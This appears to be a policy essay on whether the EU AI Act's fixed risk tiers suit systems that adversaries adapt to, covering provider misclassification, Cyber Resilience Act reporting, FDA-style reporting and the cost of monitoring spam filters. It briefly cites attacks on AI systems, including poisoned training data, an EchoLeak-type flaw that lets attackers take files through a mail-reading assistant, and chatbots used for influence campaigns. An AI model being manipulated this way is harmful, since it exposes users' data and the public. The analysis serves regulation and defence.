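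The European Union judges safeguards against the state of the art, so one that is adequate today may not be next year. Suitable measures include training the model to refuse, filtering its output, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. Companies that run a system on their own platform may have to follow up on misuse, within the limits of privacy law. If anyone can download the system, lawmakers expect only the corrections that are reasonable for that kind of release, which may be few. Regulators and companies may also need to test a system by attacking it, and the ban on child abuse material does not rule out such tests where national law permits them.

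The ban covers placing a system on the market, which the Act defines as making it available for the first time. A company could therefore argue that it never broke the ban if its editor had adequate safeguards on the first day, whatever happened later. The recital's demand for corrective action after release suggests otherwise, but only a court can settle the question.

In effect, the ban contains a reclassification trigger, an event that obliges someone to reconsider a system's tier. Reports from outsiders count, so a company cannot avoid this obligation by not looking for problems itself. Failure to comply carries the highest penalty in the Act, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

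It is a single, unusual case, though. The output is easy to define, the victims are identifiable people, and hardly anyone defends the product. The people who misuse it are customers, whom the provider can refuse or ban. A spam filter's adversaries are outsiders, and missed messages are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome of every filter, so the same wording would give its provider very little guidance.

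### Providers who choose their tier

The tier rule is a classifier that labels a system based on its description. Providers know the rule and prefer one of the labels, so the theory of strategic classification predicts that some will change their descriptions to get that label.

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, mapped how this might happen. They use the word "avoision" for conduct that follows the letter of a law while defeating its purpose, and sort it by what it targets:

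- **The Act's scope.** A company might put a human step or a layer of simple rules on top of an AI system and argue that the result is no longer AI.
- **Its exemptions.** A company might present commercial work as research, or release a model as open source in a form that few others can use.
- **Its categories.** A company might market a tool for schools as a general-purpose model that happens to be good at education.

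Some of these strategies look weaker than others. The Act's definition of an AI system includes systems that produce recommendations, so having a person receive the advice probably would not take a tool outside that definition. The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines also weaken the education strategy, because they count high-risk uses as part of a system's purpose unless the provider consistently excludes them. The open-source exemption is broad, and it leaves a free spam filter like SpamAssassin outside the Act unless the filter becomes high-risk, banned or subject to transparency duties.

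Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17% to development costs. Let C be the cost of complying, R the cost of rewriting the product's description plus the customers lost by doing so, p the chance that an authority catches the provider, and F the fine. A provider that gets caught has to comply after all, so misclassifying pays if

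C > R + p × (F + C)

The table uses €400,000 for C and an invented €200,000 for R. The fines are the maximum for breaking provider obligations, which is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower).

| Provider's yearly turnover | Highest fine | Chance of getting caught at which misclassifying stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| €1 billion | €30 million | 0.7% |
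| €10 million | €300,000 | 29% |

The rule that protects small companies from ruinous fines also makes gaming much more attractive to them. If the strategy is lawful, as avoision is by definition, there is no fine, and gaming is worthwhile for a provider whenever C is greater than R.

How well the tier rule holds up then depends on R, the manipulation cost. For a specialized product, intended purpose is fairly hard to manipulate because its definition includes advertising. A company that sells software for sorting CVs would lose recruiters as customers if it stopped telling them about it. For a general assistant, R may be close to zero. The provider can exclude recruitment in its terms and marketing. If recruiters use the assistant for it anyway, Article 25 makes them the providers of a high-risk system. Many will not know this, and an authority would have to find them one by one.

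There is little evidence yet of how firms behave under the Act. Yew and colleagues found few documented cases because the Act was so new, so they relied on precedents from other fields, such as a Chrysler car designed to count as a light truck under US environmental rules. The register of opt-outs should eventually show which companies judged their listed systems not to be high-risk, but it will not show which companies avoided the list by rewording how they describe their systems.

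Adversaries such as spammers can make a correctly classified system more dangerous after release, while a provider can get its system placed in the wrong tier from the start. Both benefit from a rule that stays the same for years, because it gives them time to find the best response.

### Whether fixed tiers are a mistake

In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues against fixed tiers because risk comes from the interaction of a system with its users, its owners' incentives and the law, so it cannot be a stable property of the system. A low-risk system can become high-risk without any technical change if people deploy it differently. Regulated companies also adapt, for instance by splitting up or renaming a high-risk product, and harm moves to where the rules are weaker. Paz proposes mapping these interactions instead of relying on fixed categories, testing rules in simulations,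 and revising them as evidence comes in.

The incidents support part of Paz's argument. A malicious email became more dangerous once an assistant could read the mailbox, even though the mail filter had not changed. But Paz relies more on the theory of complex systems than on measured cases, and he goes beyond the evidence when he says that better metrics and finer categories cannot fix the problem. Brückner and Scheffer's filters, which were designed to anticipate how spammers would respond, performed better on later mail than ordinary filters did, so fixed rules can allow for adaptation if their designers plan for it. Paz's alternative is also hard to turn into law, because a small company could not work out from a map of interactions what specific steps it has to take.

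The main counterargument is legal certainty. When the European Union amended the Act, it said the old definition of a safety component was too unclear for providers to tell whether their systems were high-risk, and could make the high-risk tier too broad. The new definition gives more weight to the provider's intended purpose, but a component still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety. Lawmakers also softened the duty to train staff, citing the burden on smaller firms, and postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

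A tier that followed measured risk would be hard to apply. The filter whose provider updates it every 28 days has a miss rate that climbs from 2% to 30% and then drops back. If the law set the threshold at 16%, the filter would become high-risk in the middle of every cycle and low-risk again after the next update. Measured risk might also be easier to manipulate than stated purpose, because the provider would do the measuring. A filter keeps no record of what it missed, so a provider that checked fewer messages would find fewer failures and keep its lower tier.

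Critics can reply that certainty for providers may leave everyone else uncertain. A deployer cannot know from a "minimal risk" label whether anyone has updated the product since spammers learned to beat it. Lawmakers also accepted vague terms such as "reasonable and adequate" in the ban on intimate images when they thought the harm was serious enough. Providers of image generators now have to meet a standard that changes over time, which is a real burden, but adopting it did not immediately make the Act unworkable.

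Another objection comes from people who think the high-risk tier is already too demanding. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the Act for overregulation and calls the 2026 changes more cosmetic than real because they mostly bought time. If she is right, moving a system up a tier because criminals have started attacking it would impose heavy duties on a provider who may have done nothing wrong.

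Those duties might not even help. Hotmail kept up with spammers by retraining quickly, but a provider in the high-risk tier would have to work out whether each update was a substantial modification. An unplanned response to a new kind of attack is the update most likely to count as one.

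## Which monitoring duties would suit low-risk systems

Lawmakers could attach a few monitoring duties to low-risk systems without moving them to the high-risk tier. Some laws that apply to AI systems in every tier already impose duties of this kind.

### Security rules that ignore the AI tiers

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, covers "products with digital elements", which are hardware and software products that can connect to a device or a network. A mail filter sold as a program is one of them. The Act also covers processing on the manufacturer's own servers if the product needs it to perform one of its functions, so it would probably cover the filter that runs on the servers behind a mail app. It is less clear whether the Act covers a mail service that people reach only through a web browser.

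Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to assess a product's security risks, keep the assessment up to date, test the product regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and supply free security updates, normally for at least five years. The assessment must consider reasonably foreseeable use as well as the intended purpose. Products on the market by that date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them.

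The reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026, and they cover older products. Once a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send details within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. It must then submit a final report within two weeks of a fix becoming available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, and the final report is due a month later. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

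According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's briefing *CRA reporting obligations*, a customer complaint or media report can trigger the reporting deadline, but manufacturers do not have to search their old products for problems. Like the AI Act's reporting deadline, this one would therefore not have helped Meta discover the abuse of its password resets sooner. The deadline is also hard to check because, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the reporting platform does not yet record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability. The evidence has to come from the manufacturer's own records.

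The Cyber Resilience Act has its own product classes. Its "important" products, which face stricter conformity assessment, include "software that searches for, removes, or quarantines malicious software". According to the consultancy Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the class depends on a product's core function, not its extra features. A mail security product whose main job is to catch infected attachments could therefore be "important" under this law and minimal-risk under another EU law.

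Volunteers who give a filter away outside any commercial activity are not manufacturers, and authorities cannot fine the foundations that support open-source software. But a company that builds SpamAssassin into a product it sells is responsible for the whole product. The company must report an exploited flaw in a borrowed component only if attackers exploited it in the company's own product, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Even when it doesn't have to report the flaw, it must deal with it and tell whoever maintains the component.

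### Whether beating a filter exploits a vulnerability

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. Read literally, this definition includes a filter's susceptibility to padded messages. The Act also forbids manufacturers to release products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Since every designer knows that some disguised spam will get through, hardly anyone could lawfully sell a spam filter under the literal reading.

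The reporting duty also requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited the flaw "in a system without permission of the system owner". A spammer sends a message to a server that accepts mail from anyone, and the filter sorts it wrongly. It is a stretch to call that an unauthorized use of the system. An incident is severe if it can harm the protection of important data or functions, or if it can bring malicious code into a user's network. Applied to the cases in this field, the definitions seem to give these results:

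| Event | Does the manufacturer have to report it? |
|---|---|
| A padded advertisement reaches the inbox | No |
| A fake invoice reaches an accounts department | Probably not |
| Attackers use a flaw that lets infected attachments through | Arguably yes |
| Attackers poison the training data, and the filter blocks legitimate mail | Arguably yes |
| Researchers find an EchoLeak-type flaw that nobody has used | No |
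| Attackers use an EchoLeak-type flaw to take files | Yes |
| Hijackers use a missing check to reset passwords | Yes |

The Act therefore covers hijacking much better than evasion. It also does little about misuse, since a propagandist who asks a chatbot for articles exploits no flaw in the ordinary sense. The Commission could issue guidance to clarify how the Act treats classifiers. The guidance would not bind the courts, but Jones Day, in *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026), expects authorities to use such guidance to interpret the Act consistently.

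For risks that the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out, parts of the EU's General Product Safety Regulation apply to digital products with no specific safety law of their own. In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, which discusses a draft of the AI Act, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) described this law as the safety net for AI below the high-risk tier. They expected authorities to be able to recall a system whose risk went beyond what was acceptable in normal or foreseeable use. Authorities could use such a test when adversaries make a product more dangerous. But general product safety law protects the health and safety of consumers, so it would not help a company that paid a fake invoice, though it might apply to a health chatbot that strangers had manipulated into giving dangerous advice.

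### How US medical device law separates class from reporting

The AI Act uses the same tier to set both the checks before sale and the reports afterwards, whereas US medical device law requires reports from every tier. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes. Most class I devices, such as bandages, need no review before sale, while class III devices, such as pacemakers, need full approval. Manufacturers in all three classes must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, normally within 30 days of learning of them. They must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Reports on a class I device can therefore show that its class is wrong, and the FDA can move a type of device to another class when new evidence appears.

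Since 2022, the law has also let a manufacturer ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the expected changes, how it will test them and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan for a spam filter might provide for weekly retraining on new mail, with a return to the previous version if the false-alarm rate on a test set rises above 0.5%. Such a plan would remove the worry that a quick response to spammers counts as a substantial modification. The Cyber Resilience Act raises the same worry, although the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* welcomed revisions that make routine security fixes less likely to bring disproportionate burdens.

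The comparison with medical devices has limits. A patient with a failed implant usually sees a doctor, who can link the injury to the device, but someone who has paid a fake invoice may never connect the loss to the mail filter. The FDA's system also depends on knowing who makes each device, and nobody keeps a list of minimal-risk AI systems.

### No agreed method to copy

Regulators could not adopt an industry standard for monitoring either, because there is none. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects practitioners' views for NIST, the US standards agency. It draws on three workshops held in 2025 with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers, mostly with generative AI in mind. It records opinions and open questions and is not official guidance.

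Open questions included who should monitor a system, how often, and whether the amount of monitoring should depend on the system's level of risk. One participant asked when an AI feature inside a larger product becomes too minor to be worth monitoring separately, a question that applies to most spam filters. Others wanted "deviation thresholds", set in advance, that would trigger a review. According to the literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed, correct labels for live data often arrive late, cost a lot or never become available.

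### Seven duties, from lightest to heaviest

The case against fixed tiers depends on four claims: adversaries' adaptation worsens a system's performance, the added harm is large, the tier rule does not account for that harm, and monitoring would reveal it at an acceptable cost. Different monitoring duties are relevant to different claims.

| Duty | Who does what, and when | Claims it bears on |
|---|---|---|
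| Voluntary code | Provider monitors on terms it chooses | Cost only |
| Contact point | Provider reads and acts on outside reports as they arrive | Performance, cost |
| Incident reporting in every tier | Provider tells an authority within days of learning of serious harm | Harm, tier rule |
| Declared update interval | Provider states at sale how often it will update the system, and until when | Performance |
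| Sampling with a reclassification trigger | Provider labels a random sample each month and reassesses the tier if failures pass a limit | Performance, tier rule |
| Spot checks | Authority tests chosen products without warning | Performance, cost |
| Permission that expires | Provider applies again at fixed intervals | Tier rule |

Voluntary codes under the AI Act cost the least, and mail companies monitored well without one. But participants in the NIST workshops pointed out that companies have little incentive to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them. A voluntary code is unlikely to change that for harms customers do not see.

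A contact point costs little more than a mailbox and someone to read it. From December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to offer one that does not rely on automated tools alone. A useful version for AI systems would add a duty to act on credible reports, as the ban on intimate images made without consent already does. But a contact point catches only the failures people notice. According to work that Rao and colleagues cite, people also do not report problems when doing so takes too much effort or they do not know they can.

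Incident reporting in every tier would follow the medical device model. It would supply a count of serious incidents, which nobody now publishes, and give the Commission documented harm to consider when it revises the high-risk list. The Cyber Resilience Act has two rules worth borrowing. Reporting an incident does not in itself increase a company's liability, and authorities cannot fine micro and small enterprises for missing the 24-hour deadline. The main difficulty is attribution. If a fraudulent email passes a filter and persuades an employee to make a bank transfer, the filter's provider may never hear of the loss, so a duty that starts when the provider learns of an incident would not apply.

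If providers declared how often they update a spam filter, buyers could judge whether it is likely to stay unchanged while spammers adapt. The nearest existing rule is the Cyber Resilience Act's requirement to state, at the time of purchase, the month and year when support ends, but that date doesn't show how often updates come. A provider could promise an update at least every seven days, and a small office could compare two products on that promise. But a provider could keep the promise with trivial updates. Participants in the NIST workshops raised this danger, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being informative once people have a reason to hit it.

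Permission that expires is the heaviest option, and it would be far too slow and expensive for low-risk systems. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a digitally signed certificate, with an expiry date, for each deployment of a high-risk system. The issuer could revoke it after a serious incident or if the model's performance drifted. Spammers adapted to some of Hotmail's techniques within a week, so even annual renewal would lag far behind them. If a million systems needed renewal every year and each took an official one day, renewals would require about 4,500 full-time staff. And if a spam filter's permission lapsed, its users would receive all the spam.

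### How many messages a provider would have to check

Sampling is the only duty in the list that measures a filter's miss rate on real mail, so its cost deserves a calculation. Suppose a filter misses 1% of spam at release, and the law requires a reassessment if the rate rises to 3%. Each month the provider checks a random sample of spam. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and it wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of noticing a rise to 3%. The usual approximation, based on the bell curve, gives the number of spam messages to check:

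n ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) ÷ (0.03 − 0.01)]² ≈ 236

Here 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve that match a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. The result, roughly 240, is too low, because a filter can only miss a whole number of messages. The exact binomial probabilities are:

| Spam messages checked | Misses that raise the alarm | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of noticing a rise to 3% |
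|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 5 or more | 9.5% | 84.9% |
| 240 | 6 or more | 3.5% | 72.8% |
| 262 | 6 or more | 4.96% | 79.98% |
| 301 | 7 or more | 3.3% | 80.01% |

With 240 messages, the provider has to accept either too many false alarms or too little statistical power. With 262, the test misses the power target by 0.02 of a percentage point, which is too small a gap to matter to a regulator. The smallest sample that strictly meets both targets is 301.

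The provider needs 262 spam messages but does not know in advance which messages are spam. If half of all incoming mail is spam, it has to label about 520 messages, which takes a little over four hours a month at 30 seconds each. Detecting a smaller change requires a much larger sample. By the same approximation, noticing a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 790 spam messages.

The required sample is 262 messages whether a service has 100 million mailboxes or 20, so the work per user is negligible for the large service and substantial for the small one. A law could let small providers pool their samples if they use the same filter with the same settings. It could also exempt them, but then nobody would be monitoring the small offices with old filters.

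Even if a filter's miss rate never changes, twelve monthly samples have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The provider could reassess the tier only after two alarms in a row, which cuts the chance of a false reassessment to about 0.25% for any two consecutive months. If the miss rate does rise to 3%, the chance that both samples detect it is 64%.

The provider also chooses when to sample. If a filter gets worse between updates and recovers with each one, the provider can get a misleadingly good result by sampling just after an update. Drawing messages at random from the whole month would prevent this.

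A more serious problem is that sampling measures the miss rate, while the worst harm comes from rare messages. If one spam message in 1,000 is a targeted fraud, a sample of 262 has a 23% chance of containing even one. Kretschmer and colleagues make the same objection to human oversight in general, arguing that outcomes that must never happen may be too rare to appear in a representative sample. A filter could pass every monthly test while letting through most of the fraudulent invoices sent to it.

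### Reading other people's mail

Somebody has to read the sampled messages to label them, which raises a privacy problem. Hotmail avoided most of it by asking volunteers to label their own mail, but the people who had written to those volunteers had not consented. A small provider may have too few volunteers for a random sample, and people who volunteer may not receive typical mail. Rao and colleagues list privacy among the main barriers to monitoring and cite a trade-off between protecting users and getting detailed results.

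Some signals can be collected without reading messages, such as the number of password-reset links sent to the wrong addresses. Users' spam reports are another, but they leave out frauds that fooled the user.

Spot checks avoid private mail. The Cyber Resilience Act will require authorities to run coordinated "sweeps" of product categories, and inspectors may buy products under a cover identity. An authority could set up test mailboxes behind a filter and send them spam it had written or collected. The test would have to be adaptive, with a stated number of tries. ENISA can propose categories for a sweep based on the reports it receives, so reporting would help authorities decide where to look.

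However, a test with invented mail cannot measure what real users lose, and large services might recognize the test accounts. Authorities would also have to keep up with spammers' tools, which change faster than most public budgets do.

### Information that helps attackers

Publishing monitoring results can help attackers. Spammers could use a table of miss rates to choose which filter to attack first, and an exact update schedule to estimate how long a new trick is likely to last. They could also test messages through a contact point that confirms whether a message should have been blocked.

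Most of these problems have simple remedies. A provider can publish the longest interval between updates without giving dates, report miss rates only to the authority, and acknowledge complaints without explaining the filter's decision. The Cyber Resilience Act similarly lets a manufacturer with good reason wait to publish details of a flaw until users have had the chance to install the fix. Publishing a threshold does less damage. If spammers held back some of their mail to keep a filter's miss rate below 3%, recipients would get less spam, as the threshold intended. But a fraudster who sends one message a week would not need to hold back.

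### Too many alarms for the supervisors

A duty on every low-risk system would also produce many false alarms. If a million systems had to run the monthly test, a false-alarm rate of 5% would mean about 50,000 unchanged systems raising an alarm every month. If 50 systems had become worse and the test caught 40 of them, only about one alarm in 1,250 would be genuine. Officials who investigated the false alarms would have less time for systems that screen job applicants or run water supplies. In its 2026 amendments, the European Union already called for enough permanent staff at the AI Office to do its existing work.

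This is a strong argument against a general sampling duty, but it is much weaker against requiring a contact point or incident reporting, where the work arises only when somebody has noticed a problem. Spot checks also let the authority decide how many systems to examine.

### Harm to outsiders

A monitoring duty adds little where a provider would monitor anyway. The history of spam filters suggests that providers will monitor voluntarily when the people harmed are customers who notice the harm and can leave. They have less reason to monitor when the harm falls on outsiders. If no adversary gains from a system's failure, ordinary drift is the main worry, and an occasional test will usually be enough. A duty should therefore matter most where an adversary gains from the failure and the harm falls on outsiders.

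| System and failure | Does an adversary gain? | Who bears the harm? | Value of a duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video game opponent plays badly | Hardly ever | Players, who notice | Very low |
| Large mail service delivers advertisements | Yes | Its users, who notice | Low |
| Large mail service blocks good mail | Rarely | Senders and recipients, who often do not notice | Moderate |
| Small office's old filter delivers phishing | Yes | The office, then its business partners if criminals take over a mailbox | Moderate |
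| Support assistant resets the wrong passwords | Yes | Account owners who never used the assistant | High |
| Chatbot helps with an influence campaign | Yes | The public, often in another country | High |

Spam filters, the usual example in this debate, are mostly in the middle of the table. The strongest candidates for monitoring duties are assistants and chatbots, many of which are in the limited-risk tier and have only transparency duties.

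OpenAI found both influence campaigns itself and published its findings voluntarily, so a law might have added little more than a deadline and a standard form. But a company can stop publishing whenever it likes. Its reports also cover only what it chose to look for, and a competitor with a similar chatbot need not look at all. A duty to report incidents would at least make the reports comparable, though it would not require a company to look for incidents.

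Liability is another way to make providers care about harm to outsiders. Kretschmer and colleagues prefer it to detailed rules set in advance, and they propose dividing it between developers and deployers according to where the harm comes from. They also note that adversaries can change a model's data on purpose, and that retraining may be worthwhile for society even when it costs a firm more than the firm gains. The provider that bears only a quarter of the losses and updates half as often as it should is in this position. If it had to pay for all the losses, it would choose the better interval without a regulator setting one. But a victim would first have to connect the loss to a particular system and show that the provider should have prevented it. Few victims could do this without logs, update records and a history of complaints, so liability would work better alongside some of the lighter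 duties than in place of them.

The conditions in the table can also change, since adversaries may ignore a system until enough people use it. A law that looked for an adversary only at release would repeat the mistake of the fixed tier. Providers could instead reassess a system after events that they cannot help knowing about:

- they give it a new power, such as resetting passwords or reading a user's files;
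- its number of users passes a set level;
- somebody sends a credible report that people are getting around its safeguards.

None of these events requires a provider to read private mail or label a sample, and a provider with a small, simple product might go years without one. The first would have made Meta review its support assistant before launch, but a reviewer would have found the bug only by testing the account check. It would not have helped against the influence campaigns, because they involved no new power. Detecting those campaigns depended on somebody searching the accounts for misuse.
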